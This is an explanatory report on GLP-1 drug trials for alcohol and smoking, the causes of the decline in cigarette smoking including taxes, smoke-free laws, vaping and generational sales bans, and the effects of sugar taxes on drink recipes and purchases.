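Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low weekly doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 Americans who had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session where they could drink. In daily life they craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on as many days as the placebo group, and their average intake across all days was no lower.

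A Danish group had earlier tested exenatide for 26 weeks in people seeking treatment for their drinking. The drug weakened the response of the brain's reward areas to pictures of alcohol, but it did not reduce heavy drinking overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that it helped participants with obesity, so the group's next trial enrolled only people with obesity.

In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 108 people in Copenhagen to weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water for 26 weeks. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to manage cravings and avoid relapse. The injection pen clicks, so participants wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones while a nurse gave the injection, to keep them from knowing which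 treatment they received.

The researchers defined a heavy drinking day as one with at least 60 grams of pure alcohol for a man or 48 grams for a woman. Both groups began with about 17 such days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide, to about five days a month, and by 26.4 points on placebo, to about nine. After adjustment for the starting level, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month (95 percent confidence interval, about one and a half to six and a half days).

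A blood test supports the difference between the groups but casts doubt on how much people said they had cut down. The average level of phosphatidyl ethanol, a substance that forms in the blood after drinking, fell on semaglutide but did not change on placebo, even though the placebo group reported drinking nearly half as much alcohol as before.

Many participants could probably guess which injection they were getting. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 11.2 kg, compared with 2.2 kg on placebo, and 57 percent had nausea, compared with 7 percent. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere. People who believe the treatment is working may try harder, which would also lower the blood marker.

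*Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, compares semaglutide favourably with existing drugs. Doctors would need to treat 4.3 people with semaglutide for one more person to drop two levels on a four-level scale of drinking risk, compared with seven or more for approved drugs. But the confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 30, so we can't conclude from the trial that semaglutide is better.

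The third trial tested semaglutide tablets in 50 adults in Colorado who wanted treatment for their drinking. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that the trial missed its primary endpoint, the main test the researchers had chosen in advance, because semaglutide did not significantly reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. The drug did reduce heavy drinking days and the number of drinks people had on the days they drank. The two groups' weight changes did not differ significantly over the eight weeks, which hints that less drinking doesn't depend on weight loss. However, the researchers had no blood marker to check participants' reports of their drinking, and they regard the results as a reason for larger trials.

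| Trial | Participants | Length | Main test | Average intake over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 48, not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | Less alcohol drunk in the laboratory | No significant difference |
| Copenhagen, 2026 | 108, seeking treatment, all with obesity | 26 weeks | Fewer heavy drinking days | Lower on semaglutide |
| Colorado, 2026 | 50, seeking treatment, all overweight or obese | 8 weeks | No significant effect on craving after cues | No significant difference |

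In all three trials, people on semaglutide had fewer drinks on the days when they drank. The evidence that they drank on fewer days is weaker, and even in the Copenhagen trial the increase in alcohol-free days narrowly missed statistical significance. The drug seems better at helping people stop after a drink or two than at removing the wish to start.

### Smoking and other drugs

Nicotine has been a harder target. In *GLP-1 agonists for smoking cessation and post-cessation weight management*, Heshmati, Mahmoodianfard and colleagues (2026) found only two suitable trials, with 337 smokers in total. In one, 63 percent of people who took dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, alongside a standard quitting medicine had stopped smoking after 12 weeks, compared with 65 percent on placebo. In the other, 46 percent quit on exenatide and nicotine patches, compared with 27 percent on patches alone.

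The combined odds of quitting smoking were 1.36 times as high with a GLP-1 drug, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 3.35, so the drugs could have lowered the odds or raised them substantially. The drugs limited weight gain, leaving people about 4 kg lighter than the placebo group. That could help indirectly, because weight gain is a common reason for going back to cigarettes.

The alcohol trials also included some smokers. In Hendershot and colleagues' trial, smokers on semaglutide cut down on cigarettes more than those on placebo, but Klausen and colleagues found no effect among the 31 smokers in theirs.

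For other drugs, most of the evidence comes from rodents. *Tirzepatide attenuates mesolimbic cocaine-evoked dopamine levels and reduces cocaine taking* found that male rodents sought and took less cocaine after a dose of tirzepatide, but *Addiction as a cardiometabolic disease* reports no large randomized trials in people who use cocaine or other stimulants. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* (Patil, Jha and Jha, 2026) found 33 registered trials, most of them on alcohol and nicotine, so more results should follow.

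### Stopping, and paying to continue

Weight returns after people stop the drug, much as spending does. In an extension of STEP 1, a large trial of semaglutide for obesity, participants stopped both the injections and the trial's diet and exercise programme, and within a year they regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. The drug suppresses appetite while it is in the body but doesn't appear to change it permanently. It is unknown whether the Copenhagen patients' drinking also returned, because the researchers collected no data on it after week 26.

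Lasting benefit therefore probably requires lasting treatment, which is expensive. Semaglutide for weight loss reached American pharmacies in 2021 at a list price of about $1,350 a month. Its maker has since offered it for a few hundred dollars a month to people who pay for it themselves. A household that spends $800 a month on groceries and cuts that by 5.3 percent saves about $42, a small part of the drug's price.

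Even so, Americans have taken up the drugs quickly. The economist Diamond reports that 10 percent of adults had started one by the end of 2024. Among women with a history of obesity, 9 percent had started one to lose weight, compared with fewer than 3 percent of other women. So the drugs reach people in need better than many tools for self-restraint. But people who take them for weight loss tend to be younger and wealthier, probably in part because of the price.

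### How food companies respond

Food companies can sell to people while they take the drug and again after they stop. MediaPost's *GLP-1 Meds Reduce Grocery Spending By 6%* names Nestlé as one of many companies targeting users. Nestlé's Vital Pursuit range offers small, high-protein frozen meals, which suit people who eat little and need to protect their muscles. Dubach's blog post *Ozempic is Reshaping the Fast Food Industry* describes companies hurrying to add protein and remove artificial dyes while blaming weak sales on inflation.

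Such products fit the drug's effect and may benefit users. Hristakeva suggests in *No-Hunger Games* that companies could also use tailored marketing and promote fresh produce. But a company could test recipes on users to find the flavours and textures that still tempt them. In Tinbergen's column, the drug lowers internal motivation, and a seller can compensate by strengthening outside cues until the total reaches the threshold again.

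For now, companies may have little need to do so. By mid-2024, just over 16 percent of American households included a GLP-1 user. If those households had previously spent as much as others and then cut their spending by 5.3 percent, total grocery sales would fall by less than 1 percent. Makers of savoury snacks would lose more, but they can expect many of those customers to return.

### Restored control or a treated customer?

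One view is that the drugs restore control. Many users have wanted to eat or drink less for years, and the drugs help them do it. They also replace dozens of decisions in front of the fridge with one injection a week, which works better for people who plan well but give in when tempted. The trial results fit this view, since people who still chose to drink had fewer drinks when they did.

The other view is that the drugs treat the buyer without changing the product. Children and people who can't afford treatment still face the same snacks and adverts. The green-energy experiment that Chater and Loewenstein cite also suggests that an effective drug might weaken support for measures such as sugar taxes, although a drug may not have the same effect as a nudge.

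Both views are right about different people. A patient with obesity who responds well and can keep paying does gain control, and waiting for food companies to change would be a poor alternative. But the drugs are an incomplete defence for a whole society, because they protect people only while they are taking them. They also act on only a few drives. The trials concern food, alcohol and other drugs, and provide no evidence that a weekly injection would help someone leave a slot machine or close a feed.

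## Cigarettes: how smoking fell

About 42 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1965, and about 9 percent did in 2025. Higher prices and news of the harm probably caused most of the decline. Smoke-free laws helped, partly by changing where people thought it acceptable to smoke. But the decline was slow, and smoking remains common among poorer and less educated people.

In the longest official series, the U.S. adult cigarette smoking rate fell 77 percent, from 42.4 percent in 1965 to 9.9 percent in 2024, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Rate Falls to Historic Low* (2026). AP (2026) reports a preliminary figure of 9 percent for 2025, from a government survey of more than 24,200 adults. The government now defines a smoker as someone who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes and still smokes every day or some days.

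### From the rolling machine to the plain packet

Workers rolled cigarettes by hand until the 1880s, when James Bonsack's new machine began to do the work of dozens of people. James Duke's tobacco company used the machine to make cheap cigarettes and advertised them heavily. Smokers could inhale the mild smoke deeply, and inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds.

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with patients who did not. The cancer patients were more likely to smoke, and to smoke heavily. Nearly all the men in the British study smoked, and much of the evidence came from differences in how much they smoked. Rose later pointed out that if they had all smoked the same amount, the comparison would not have shown a link between smoking and lung cancer.

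In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry denied this for decades and sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers. Congress required a warning on every packet from 1966. The next year the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, applied its Fairness Doctrine to cigarettes, so stations that ran cigarette adverts also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette sales per adult fell. When Congress banned cigarette adverts from television and radio in 1971, stations no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and for a while sales per adult rose again.

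Rules about where people could smoke came next. Minnesota required separate smoking areas in 1975, and in 2004 Ireland banned smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, commits its members to measures that include taxes, smoke-free places, warnings and limits on advertising. In 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, a drab brown packet with the brand name in standard lettering. Plain packaging removes a cue, in Tinbergen's sense. The effect of plain packaging alone is hard to measure because Australia enlarged its picture warnings at the same time and began a series of large tax rises a year later.

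### What a price rise does

Most estimates of the price elasticity of cigarettes fall between −0.2 and −0.6, with an average of −0.4, according to *The health, poverty, and financial consequences of a cigarette price increase* (2018). Suppose 100 smokers each smoke 15 cigarettes a day, and a tax raises the price of a pack from $8 to $12, or by 50 percent. With an elasticity of −0.4, they would smoke about 20 percent less, or 1,200 cigarettes a day instead of 1,500. About half of such a fall comes from quitting, so about 10 people would stop and the other 90 would cut down to about 13 a day.

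The government gains too. If the tax goes from $4 to $8 a pack, its revenue rises from $300 to $480 a day, even though people buy fewer packs.

Simple multiplication fails for larger changes. After adjustment for inflation, the average American pack rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019, according to *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*. That is a rise of 277 percent, and multiplying it by 0.4 would give a fall in smoking of more than 100 percent. Economists often use a curve instead, in which the quantity Q changes with the price P as

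Q₂/Q₁ = (P₂/P₁)ᵉ

where e is the elasticity. The price ratio is 3.77, and 3.77 to the power of −0.4 is 0.59, so people would smoke 41 percent fewer cigarettes. If half of the response comes from quitting, the elasticity for the number of smokers is about −0.2, and that number would fall by 23 percent.

The share of American adults who smoked fell by 44 percent, from about 25 percent in 1993 to about 14 percent in 2019. By this rough calculation, price accounts for about half of the fall, but that estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. The SimSmoke model uses −0.6 for ages 14 to 17 and −0.1 for ages 35 to 64, and at −0.1 the same price rise would cut the number of smokers by only 12 percent.

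A joint monograph by the US National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization, quoted in Tobacconomics' *Tobacco Tax Increases Remain Most Effective Policy for Reducing Tobacco Use*, describes raising tobacco taxes and prices as "the single most consistently effective tool for reducing tobacco use". The economists Philip DeCicca, Donald Kenkel and Michael Lovenheim are more cautious. In a 2022 review, they noted that newer studies, which follow the same places before and after a tax rise, tend to find weaker effects than older ones, especially among teenagers.

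### Dividing up the credit

Researchers estimate the effect of tobacco policy by simulating the past sixty years without it. SimSmoke is a computer model of a population in which people start smoking, quit and die. Researchers run it once with the policies a country adopted and again with every policy kept as it was at an early date, then compare the results.

In a model of the United States from 1965 to 2014, all policies together cut the share of adults who smoked by an estimated total of almost 55 percent. Price rises and the Fairness Doctrine messages each cut it by about 24 percent. Smoke-free laws, help with quitting and spending on tobacco control each cut it by between 3 and 5.5 percent. These effects multiply, so two cuts of 24 percent leave 58 percent of the smokers, and three further cuts of 4 percent leave 51 percent. That is a total cut of 49 percent, which is not far from the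 model's figure.

However, the modellers took the effect of each policy from earlier studies, assuming, for example, that a strong workplace ban cuts smoking by 6 percent, and then checked the total against surveys. A different mixture of effects could match the surveys equally well. About 17 percent of adults smoked in 2014, so a cut of 55 percent implies that about 37 percent would still have smoked without the policies. If that is right, few people quit because they read about lung cancer or because their doctor told them to. It is also surprising that about three years of television messages are estimated to have cut smoking as much as five decades of price rises.

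The timing of the decline is rougher evidence of its causes. Real cigarette prices fell for much of the 1970s, because the federal tax stayed at eight cents a pack from 1951 to 1983 while other prices rose. In the model's data for 1993, strong workplace bans had only 1.5 percent coverage. Yet by then about 25 percent of adults smoked, and more than half of the total drop since 1965 had already happened. Prices rose in the 1980s, but information, counter-advertising and changing norms probably explain much of the early decline. Prices and smoke-free laws probably explain more of the later decline.

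Estimates of the lives saved also vary. Researchers using the SimSmoke model estimated that 2 million deaths had been averted by 2014, and that the total would rise to 20 million by 2065 because smoking kills slowly. Theodore Holford and colleagues compared generations and estimated 8 million over roughly the same half-century.

### How smoking became rude

After a 1988 law in Norway restricted smoking in workplaces and public places, smokers also became more considerate in private homes, where the law didn't apply. Karine Nyborg and Mari Rege (2003) set out to explain why.

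Invented numbers can simplify their explanation. A dinner guest loses 4 units of comfort by going outside to smoke. If he smokes at the table, the others' disapproval takes away 10 units times the share of smokers who normally go outside, because people mind smoke more when they are used to better manners. He goes outside if that share is above 40 percent. If it is 30 percent, disapproval takes away only 3 units, so some smokers who used to go outside start smoking at the table. Disapproval then weakens further until all of them smoke there. If the share is 50 percent, disapproval takes away 5 units, so more smokers go outside, and the share climbs until all of them do.

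Both outcomes are stable, and a country can stay in the bad one even if most people would prefer the good one. A law that sends smokers outside at work and in restaurants can get people used to seeing 50 percent of smokers go outside instead of 30. The norm then spreads to homes without enforcement. In this model, laws change customs as well as reflect them, whereas Paul Graham holds that smoking laws could pass only because customs had already changed.

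Smoke-free laws came late to the United States and then spread quickly. In the SimSmoke data, coverage by restaurant bans rose from less than 1 percent before 2002 to 77 percent by 2014, and coverage by bar bans rose from zero to 65 percent. The assumed effect of a workplace ban on smoking is small, but it may leave out some of the influence such laws have on what people consider acceptable elsewhere.

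Norms can also spread between friends. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler (2008) mapped the relatives, friends and colleagues of people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study in Massachusetts, between 1971 and 2003. Connected people tended to quit at around the same time, and those who kept smoking moved to the edges of the network. Unlike someone who quits alone through a deposit contract, a person whose friends are all quitting loses the company and the occasions for smoking.

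Critics doubt that the study proves friends influence each other's smoking, because friends tend to be alike to begin with and face the same taxes and bans. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher used similar methods on American teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends. Height cannot spread that way, so similarity and shared circumstances may also explain at least part of the clustering among smokers.

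### Who still smokes

Agaku (2026), in *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults, 2023–2024*, breaks down the American figures for 2024.

| Comparison | Group that smokes more | Group that smokes less |
|---|---|---|
| Education | High school equivalency (GED) certificate, 28.7% | Graduate degree, 2.9% |
| Family income | Below twice the poverty line, 15.8% | At least four times the poverty line, 5.6% |
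| Where people live | Rural areas, 15.4% | Urban areas, 9.0% |
| Disability | Any reported difficulty, 12.1% | None, 8.1% |

Ignorance of the harm probably doesn't explain these gaps. People with a GED have passed tests meant to show that they know as much as a high school graduate, yet they smoke at twice the rate of people whose highest qualification is an ordinary high school diploma (13.8 percent). The two groups differ in other ways, such as income, work and the people around them. In Christakis and Fowler's data, educated friends also influenced one another more than less educated friends did.

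Agaku's breakdown has no category for mental illness, and the survey leaves out people living in institutions, including long-stay psychiatric patients and prisoners. Earlier American surveys repeatedly found that adults with serious mental illness or severe psychological distress smoked at at least twice the rate of others. Psychiatric hospitals long used cigarettes to reward good behaviour, and many still let patients smoke after other hospitals had banned it.

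If a tax doesn't make these groups quit, they bear most of its cost. Daily smokers in Agaku's data smoked an average of 21 packs in 30 days, so a tax rise of $4 a pack would cost the average daily smoker $84 a month if they didn't cut down. If poorer smokers respond more to price, as most studies suggest, the tax also improves their health the most. A government can make the tax easier to defend by spending some of the revenue on help with quitting.

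Smoking has also fallen less in many poorer countries. The National Cancer Institute's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* reports that cigarettes have become less affordable in rich countries and more affordable in poorer ones. Even if taxes raise the price of a pack by 5 percent a year, cigarettes become more affordable when incomes grow by 8 percent. *Price elasticity of cigarette smoking in Bangladesh* (Huque, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant change in the country's smoking rate for over a decade. In Indonesia, one of the few countries that never joined the tobacco treaty, most men still smoke.

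### Vaping as a substitute and as a new exploit

Young Americans now use e-cigarettes, or vapes, far more than cigarettes. A vape heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. In 2024, 14.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 vaped and 3.4 percent smoked. Among people aged 65 and over, 1 percent vaped and 7.8 percent smoked.

Vaping is mostly good news for adults who already smoke. In randomized trials, nicotine vapes have helped more smokers quit than patches or gum. Britain's National Health Service says in its guide *What is the new law on tobacco* that vaping is less harmful than smoking, but that its long-term effects are still unknown and people who don't smoke shouldn't start.

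For a teenager who would never have smoked, a vape is a new way to become dependent on nicotine. Laotian Times' *Vietnam Introduces Strict Ban on E-Cigarettes, Heated Tobacco Products* (2026) reports that vaping among Vietnamese pupils aged 13 to 17 rose from 2.6 percent in 2019 to 8.1 percent in 2023.

Whether vaping improves a population's health depends on how harmful it is compared with smoking and on what share of vapers would otherwise have smoked. If vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking, ten vapers do as much harm as one smoker, so vaping is a net gain as long as more than one vaper in ten would otherwise have smoked. (This ignores people who do both.) Neither the relative harm nor the share is well known, and the share is surely much higher among 50-year-olds who used to smoke than among 15-year-olds.

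The latest American figures suggest that vaping is replacing smoking only in part, if at all. Between 2023 and 2024 smoking fell by 0.9 percentage points, to 9.9 percent, while vaping rose by 0.5 points, to 7.0 percent, an increase small enough to be chance. Use of any tobacco product fell by only 0.4 points, perhaps partly because the survey began to count nicotine pouches in 2024.

A vape can reduce harm and still exploit human drives. Someone who switches from cigarettes will probably live longer, but may also become unable to sit through a film without nicotine, because a vape, unlike a cigarette, has no natural stopping point and leaves little smell for other people to object to.

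### Bans by year of birth

A generational sales ban forbids shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, so the legal age of sale in effect rises by one year every year. Such a law spares current smokers, who would be hardest to stop, and targets the years when people start. About 83 percent of British smokers began in their teens, according to the NHS.

| Country | Cigarettes | Vapes |
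|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No sales to anyone born from 2009, starting on 1 January 2027 | Adults may buy them |
| Maldives | No sale to or use by anyone born from 2007, since November 2025 | Banned at all ages |
| Vietnam | Adults may buy them; lawmakers left out a ban for people born from 2010 | Banned at all ages |
| New Zealand | Adults may buy them; parliament repealed its generational ban in 2024 | Adults may buy them |

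The British law received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). It also covers cigarette papers and herbal cigarettes, and makes it an offence for an adult to buy tobacco for someone the ban covers. Local officials can fine shops that break it. Vapes stay legal for adults, but since 29 October 2026 businesses have not been allowed to give them away or sell them from vending machines, except in adult mental health hospitals in England. The government plans to ban vape advertising from June 2027.

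*New year, new smokefree future*, from the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, cites projections that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050, and that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. That is only two or three years' worth of current deaths from smoking, presumably because the first people the ban covers won't turn 60 until 2069 and the modellers expect smoking to decline even without it. The projections assume that a 30-year-old who can't buy cigarettes won't get them from a 32-year-old friend.

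New Zealand passed the first national law of this kind in 2022. A new coalition government announced in late 2023 that it would scrap the law, and parliament repealed it in February 2024, before the generational ban took effect. Vietnam has taken the opposite approach to Britain. VNA's *National Assembly passes three health-related laws* describes a November 2026 law that bans vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches but leaves ordinary cigarettes on sale, with the generational ban put off for further study.

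The Maldives was the first country to enforce a generational ban, according to TRT World's *Maldives enforces world’s first generational tobacco ban*. The ban also applies to tourists, and a shop that breaks it can be fined 50,000 rufiyaa (about $3,200), according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Lei aprovada proíbe venda de qualquer tipo de cigarros*. The government had already banned vapes and more than doubled the import duty on each cigarette in late 2024.

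The duty did not last. *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* (Hameed, 2026) reports that legal cigarette imports fell by 77.5 percent in 2025. With a price elasticity of −0.4, even doubling the price should cut smoking by only about a quarter, so most of that fall must have another cause, most likely smuggling. A parliamentary committee found that smuggled cigarettes had overtaken legal ones, and other smokers switched to cheaper rolling tobacco.

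In July 2026 the Maldivian parliament halved the cigarette duty, which should bring a pack down from about 250 rufiyaa to 125. Ministers cited a rate recommended by the World Health Organization but published no supporting document. The ruling party had also just lost several elections. The ban for people born in 2007 or later remains, although the same smugglers can supply them.

### Losing count

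The United States has meanwhile weakened its means of tracking smoking. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had coordinated the regular reports on adult smoking and supported state programmes. The administration also ended "Tips from Former Smokers", an advertising campaign that helped more than a million people quit, according to estimates cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

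The underlying survey continued, but the routine reports stopped. Agaku, a researcher outside government, calculated the 2024 figures from the survey data and published them through a new partnership between a medical journal and a University of Minnesota research centre. CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts* describes the partnership as filling a gap in reliable data. The CDC has since released the preliminary figure for 2025.

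A missing report matters most when products are changing. The 2023 survey left out nicotine pouches, so nobody can use it to measure how much their use grew the following year. A country that loses track of new products will take longer to notice new ways they exploit people.

### Why cigarettes may be an easier case

Several features of cigarettes helped the people who fought them. No level of smoking is safe, so officials could tell everyone to stop without explaining how much was too much. Lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, which made the cause easier to identify. Cigarettes come in standard sticks that governments can count and tax. Most smokers also wish they had never started.

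Smoke also harms bystanders, which gave non-smokers a reason to demand smoke-free places and made smoking indoors a matter of manners. Without that harm, Nyborg and Rege's mechanism would have been much weaker, since people rarely disapprove strongly of a habit that hurts only the person who has it.

Food, games and social feeds lack most of these advantages. Everyone has to eat, many people use a feed without trouble, and the harms, such as weight gain or low mood, are common problems with many causes. Higher prices should still reduce use of anything people pay for, but a tax can't easily discourage use of a free feed. Norms against use may carry over better where it affects other people. Scrolling through a phone at dinner can annoy the others at the table, but nobody is there to disapprove when a person scrolls alone in bed.

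## Sugar taxes and recipe changes

Taxes on sweet drinks cut purchases by raising the price, and a tax that depends on sugar content also gives companies a reason to put less sugar in their recipes. Before Britain announced such a levy in 2016, 52 percent of the supermarket soft drinks it could apply to contained more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019, 15 percent did. Estimates of how much the levy reduced sugar consumption differ widely, and the evidence on body weight is limited.

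### Two ways to tax a drink

Philadelphia charges distributors 1.5 cents per ounce on sweetened drinks, including those that contain only artificial sweetener. Halving the sugar in a lemonade does not lower the tax on it. A flat tax like this works only if shops raise their prices and buyers cut back.

The rate of Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which took effect in April 2018, depends on a drink's sugar content. Makers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. Pure fruit juice, drinks that are mostly milk, and companies selling less than a million litres a year were exempt.

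A company that sold 10 million litres a year of an orange drink with 7 grams of sugar per 100 ml would owe £1.8 million a year in sugar tax. If it cut the sugar to 4.9 grams, it would owe nothing, and its customers would get 30 percent less sugar even if they bought as many bottles at the same price. Cutting the sugar to 5.1 grams would save it no tax.

### From tax to price to purchases

The share of a tax that reaches the shelf price is called pass-through. In *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases*, Kaplan, White and colleagues (2024) studied flat drink taxes in Boulder, Philadelphia, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle. They compared each city with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of untaxed places with similar populations and earlier drink sales. Relative to the twins, prices rose by 33.1 percent, a pass-through of 92 percent, and the volume sold fell by 33.0 percent, an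 elasticity of −1.00.

A city tax of 1.5 cents an ounce comes to 30 cents on a 20-ounce bottle. With 92 percent pass-through, the price of an 80-cent bottle rises by about 28 cents, or 34.5 percent. With an elasticity of −1.00, a shop that sold 1,000 bottles a week would now sell about 655, and the city would collect about $197 a week in tax on them.

That result is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in volume runs from 2 to 64 percent, and the data came mostly from large chain stores. A broader review, *Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (Andreyeva, Marple and colleagues, 2022), combined results from 62 studies worldwide and found an average pass-through of 82 percent and an elasticity of −1.59. With those figures, the same shop would sell about 510 bottles.

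In one review of sugar taxes, sales fell by an average of only 15 percent because many of the taxes were small. A tax worth 10 percent of the price would raise the price by 8.2 percent and cut sales by about 13 percent. Results varied widely between places, so a city can't expect to get the average result.

The share of a tax that shops pass on to customers varies even within a city. Roberto and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages*, compared chain stores in Philadelphia with those in untaxed Baltimore. Prices rose by 0.65 cents an ounce more in Philadelphia's supermarkets than in Baltimore's, which was less than half of the tax. In pharmacies the difference was 1.56 cents, slightly more than the full tax. Bleich, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Association of a Sweetened Beverage Tax With Purchases of Beverages*, estimated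 that small independent shops in Philadelphia were passing on 137 percent of the tax after two years.

### Shopping across the city line

Sales of taxed drinks in Philadelphia's chain stores fell by 51 percent in the first year of the tax, but sales in neighbouring Pennsylvania postcodes rose by 308 million ounces, which offset about a quarter of the fall. Penn Medicine puts the net reduction at 38 percent.

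Supermarket sales fell by 59 percent after prices rose only about 12 percent relative to Baltimore. Buyers rarely react that strongly to price alone, so many probably bought their drinks elsewhere. Roberto and colleagues' data covered only about a quarter of the taxed drinks sold in the city, so some of those purchases may have moved to shops they didn't observe.

The research firm Mathematica interviewed shoppers as they left stores. Philadelphians were no more likely to shop outside the city after the tax, but those who already did became more likely to buy drinks there, or bought more of them. A family that drives to a suburban supermarket every Saturday can avoid the tax at no extra cost, while someone without a car can't.

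Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in sales around the five cities. They looked at much larger border areas, so a rise in sales at shops just over the line may not have shown up in the average. Cross-border shopping is less of a problem for national taxes, since most people live too far from a border to cross it for soft drinks.

### How British makers changed their drinks

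Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, collected product data from supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They compared the share of drinks containing more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml with the share expected if earlier trends had continued.

Seven weeks after the announcement, the share of drinks with enough sugar to be taxed had not changed. Seven weeks before the levy took effect, it was 19.5 percentage points below the trend, and by February 2019 it was 33.8 points below. More than half of the drop came before the government had collected any money. Makers had two years to find recipes that customers would accept and that would avoid the tax.

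Some of the fall may have had other causes. The same calculation for exempt juices and milk drinks gave a fall of 7.9 points, though Scarborough and colleagues saw little sign that the levy affected those drinks. Their count also gives a little-known squash as much weight as a leading cola. But *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* (Hashem, He and MacGregor, 2019) compared the labels of the same 83 fizzy drinks in 2014 and 2018 and found that average sugar had dropped from 9.1 to 5.3 grams, so companies changed existing products as well as launching new ones.

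Many companies stopped just below the threshold, where the tax gave them no reason to cut sugar further. *Extensions to the soft drinks sugar levy will affect 12% of drinks* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2026) reports that drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar rose from 2 to 8 percent of the market.

A few global brands kept their recipes. *Does a spoonful of sugar levy help the calories go down?* (Dickson et al., 2023) found that these brands on average raised prices by more than the levy, and that people bought less of them, especially colas. So when makers won't change a recipe, a tiered levy still cuts purchases by raising the price. Scarborough and colleagues found that only 31 percent of the levy on the highest tier was passed on in prices, but they used listed prices without weighting them by sales.

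A tiered tax doesn't guarantee a large cut in sugar. *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe* cites research in which the sugar content of newly launched drinks fell by 31 percent in Britain but only 6 percent in France, which also had a tiered tax. How much tax a company saves by cutting sugar probably matters, as does whether it can reach a lower tier without spoiling the taste.

### How much less sugar people consume

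The total sugar sold in British soft drinks fell 35 percent, from 135,500 tonnes in 2015 to 87,600 in 2019, according to the Institute for Government. Spread across about 66 million people, the drop is 2 grams of sugar a day each, or about 8 calories. This includes any decline that would have happened without the levy.

Other estimates lie on both sides of that figure. Dickson and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 18 calories per person per day, mostly from new recipes rather than from buyers switching drinks. The IFS also uses this estimate. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* compared purchases a year after the levy with earlier trends. The volume of top-tier drinks fell by 38 percent and of lower-tier drinks by 86 percent, but households bought more soft drinks overall. The sugar in all their soft drinks was only 8 grams, or 2.7 percent, lower per household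 per week. For a household of average size, that is about 2 calories per person per day.

These studies cover different shops and make different assumptions about what would have happened without the levy. Sugar sales were probably already falling before 2016, and a researcher who assumes that fall would have continued will estimate a smaller effect. The levy clearly removed sugar from products, but a fair range for its effect on the average diet is 2 to 18 calories a day.

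### Substitutes, sweeteners and repeal

So far there is little evidence that people widely replace sugary drinks with sweet foods such as biscuits. *Evaluation of the sugar-sweetened beverage tax in Oakland, United States, 2015–2019* found that purchases of taxed drinks fell by 27 percent over 30 months, with no significant rise in purchases of sweet snacks. The British household study found no increase in purchases of confectionery or alcohol. However, such studies record shop purchases, so they can miss a pastry bought in a café.

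People can also get sugar from drinks that the tax exempts. Scarborough and colleagues found that 65 percent of the exempt British juices and milk drinks had at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml in early 2019. The French government has proposed extending its drinks tax to sugary processed foods, which would leave fewer sugary products untaxed.

Companies can also replace sugar with artificial sweetener. In Tinbergen's terms, the new drink keeps the cue, sweetness, but drops most of the calories. This should reduce tooth decay and calorie intake, but it won't make anyone want less sweetness. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight because the long-term benefits were doubtful. Much of its evidence of harm came from observational studies, in which people may choose diet drinks because they are already gaining weight.

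A tax also needs enough political support to last. In October 2011, Denmark began taxing the saturated fat in foods such as butter, cheese and meat at 16 kroner per kilogram. Sinne Smed and colleagues (2016) estimated that saturated fat intake fell by 4 percent, though most people ate more salt. Food companies and shops complained about paperwork and lost jobs, and Danes could avoid the tax by buying butter in Germany. Parliament abolished the tax from January 2013 and cancelled a planned sugar tax. The fat tax lasted only 15 months, too short a time to learn whether it improved health.

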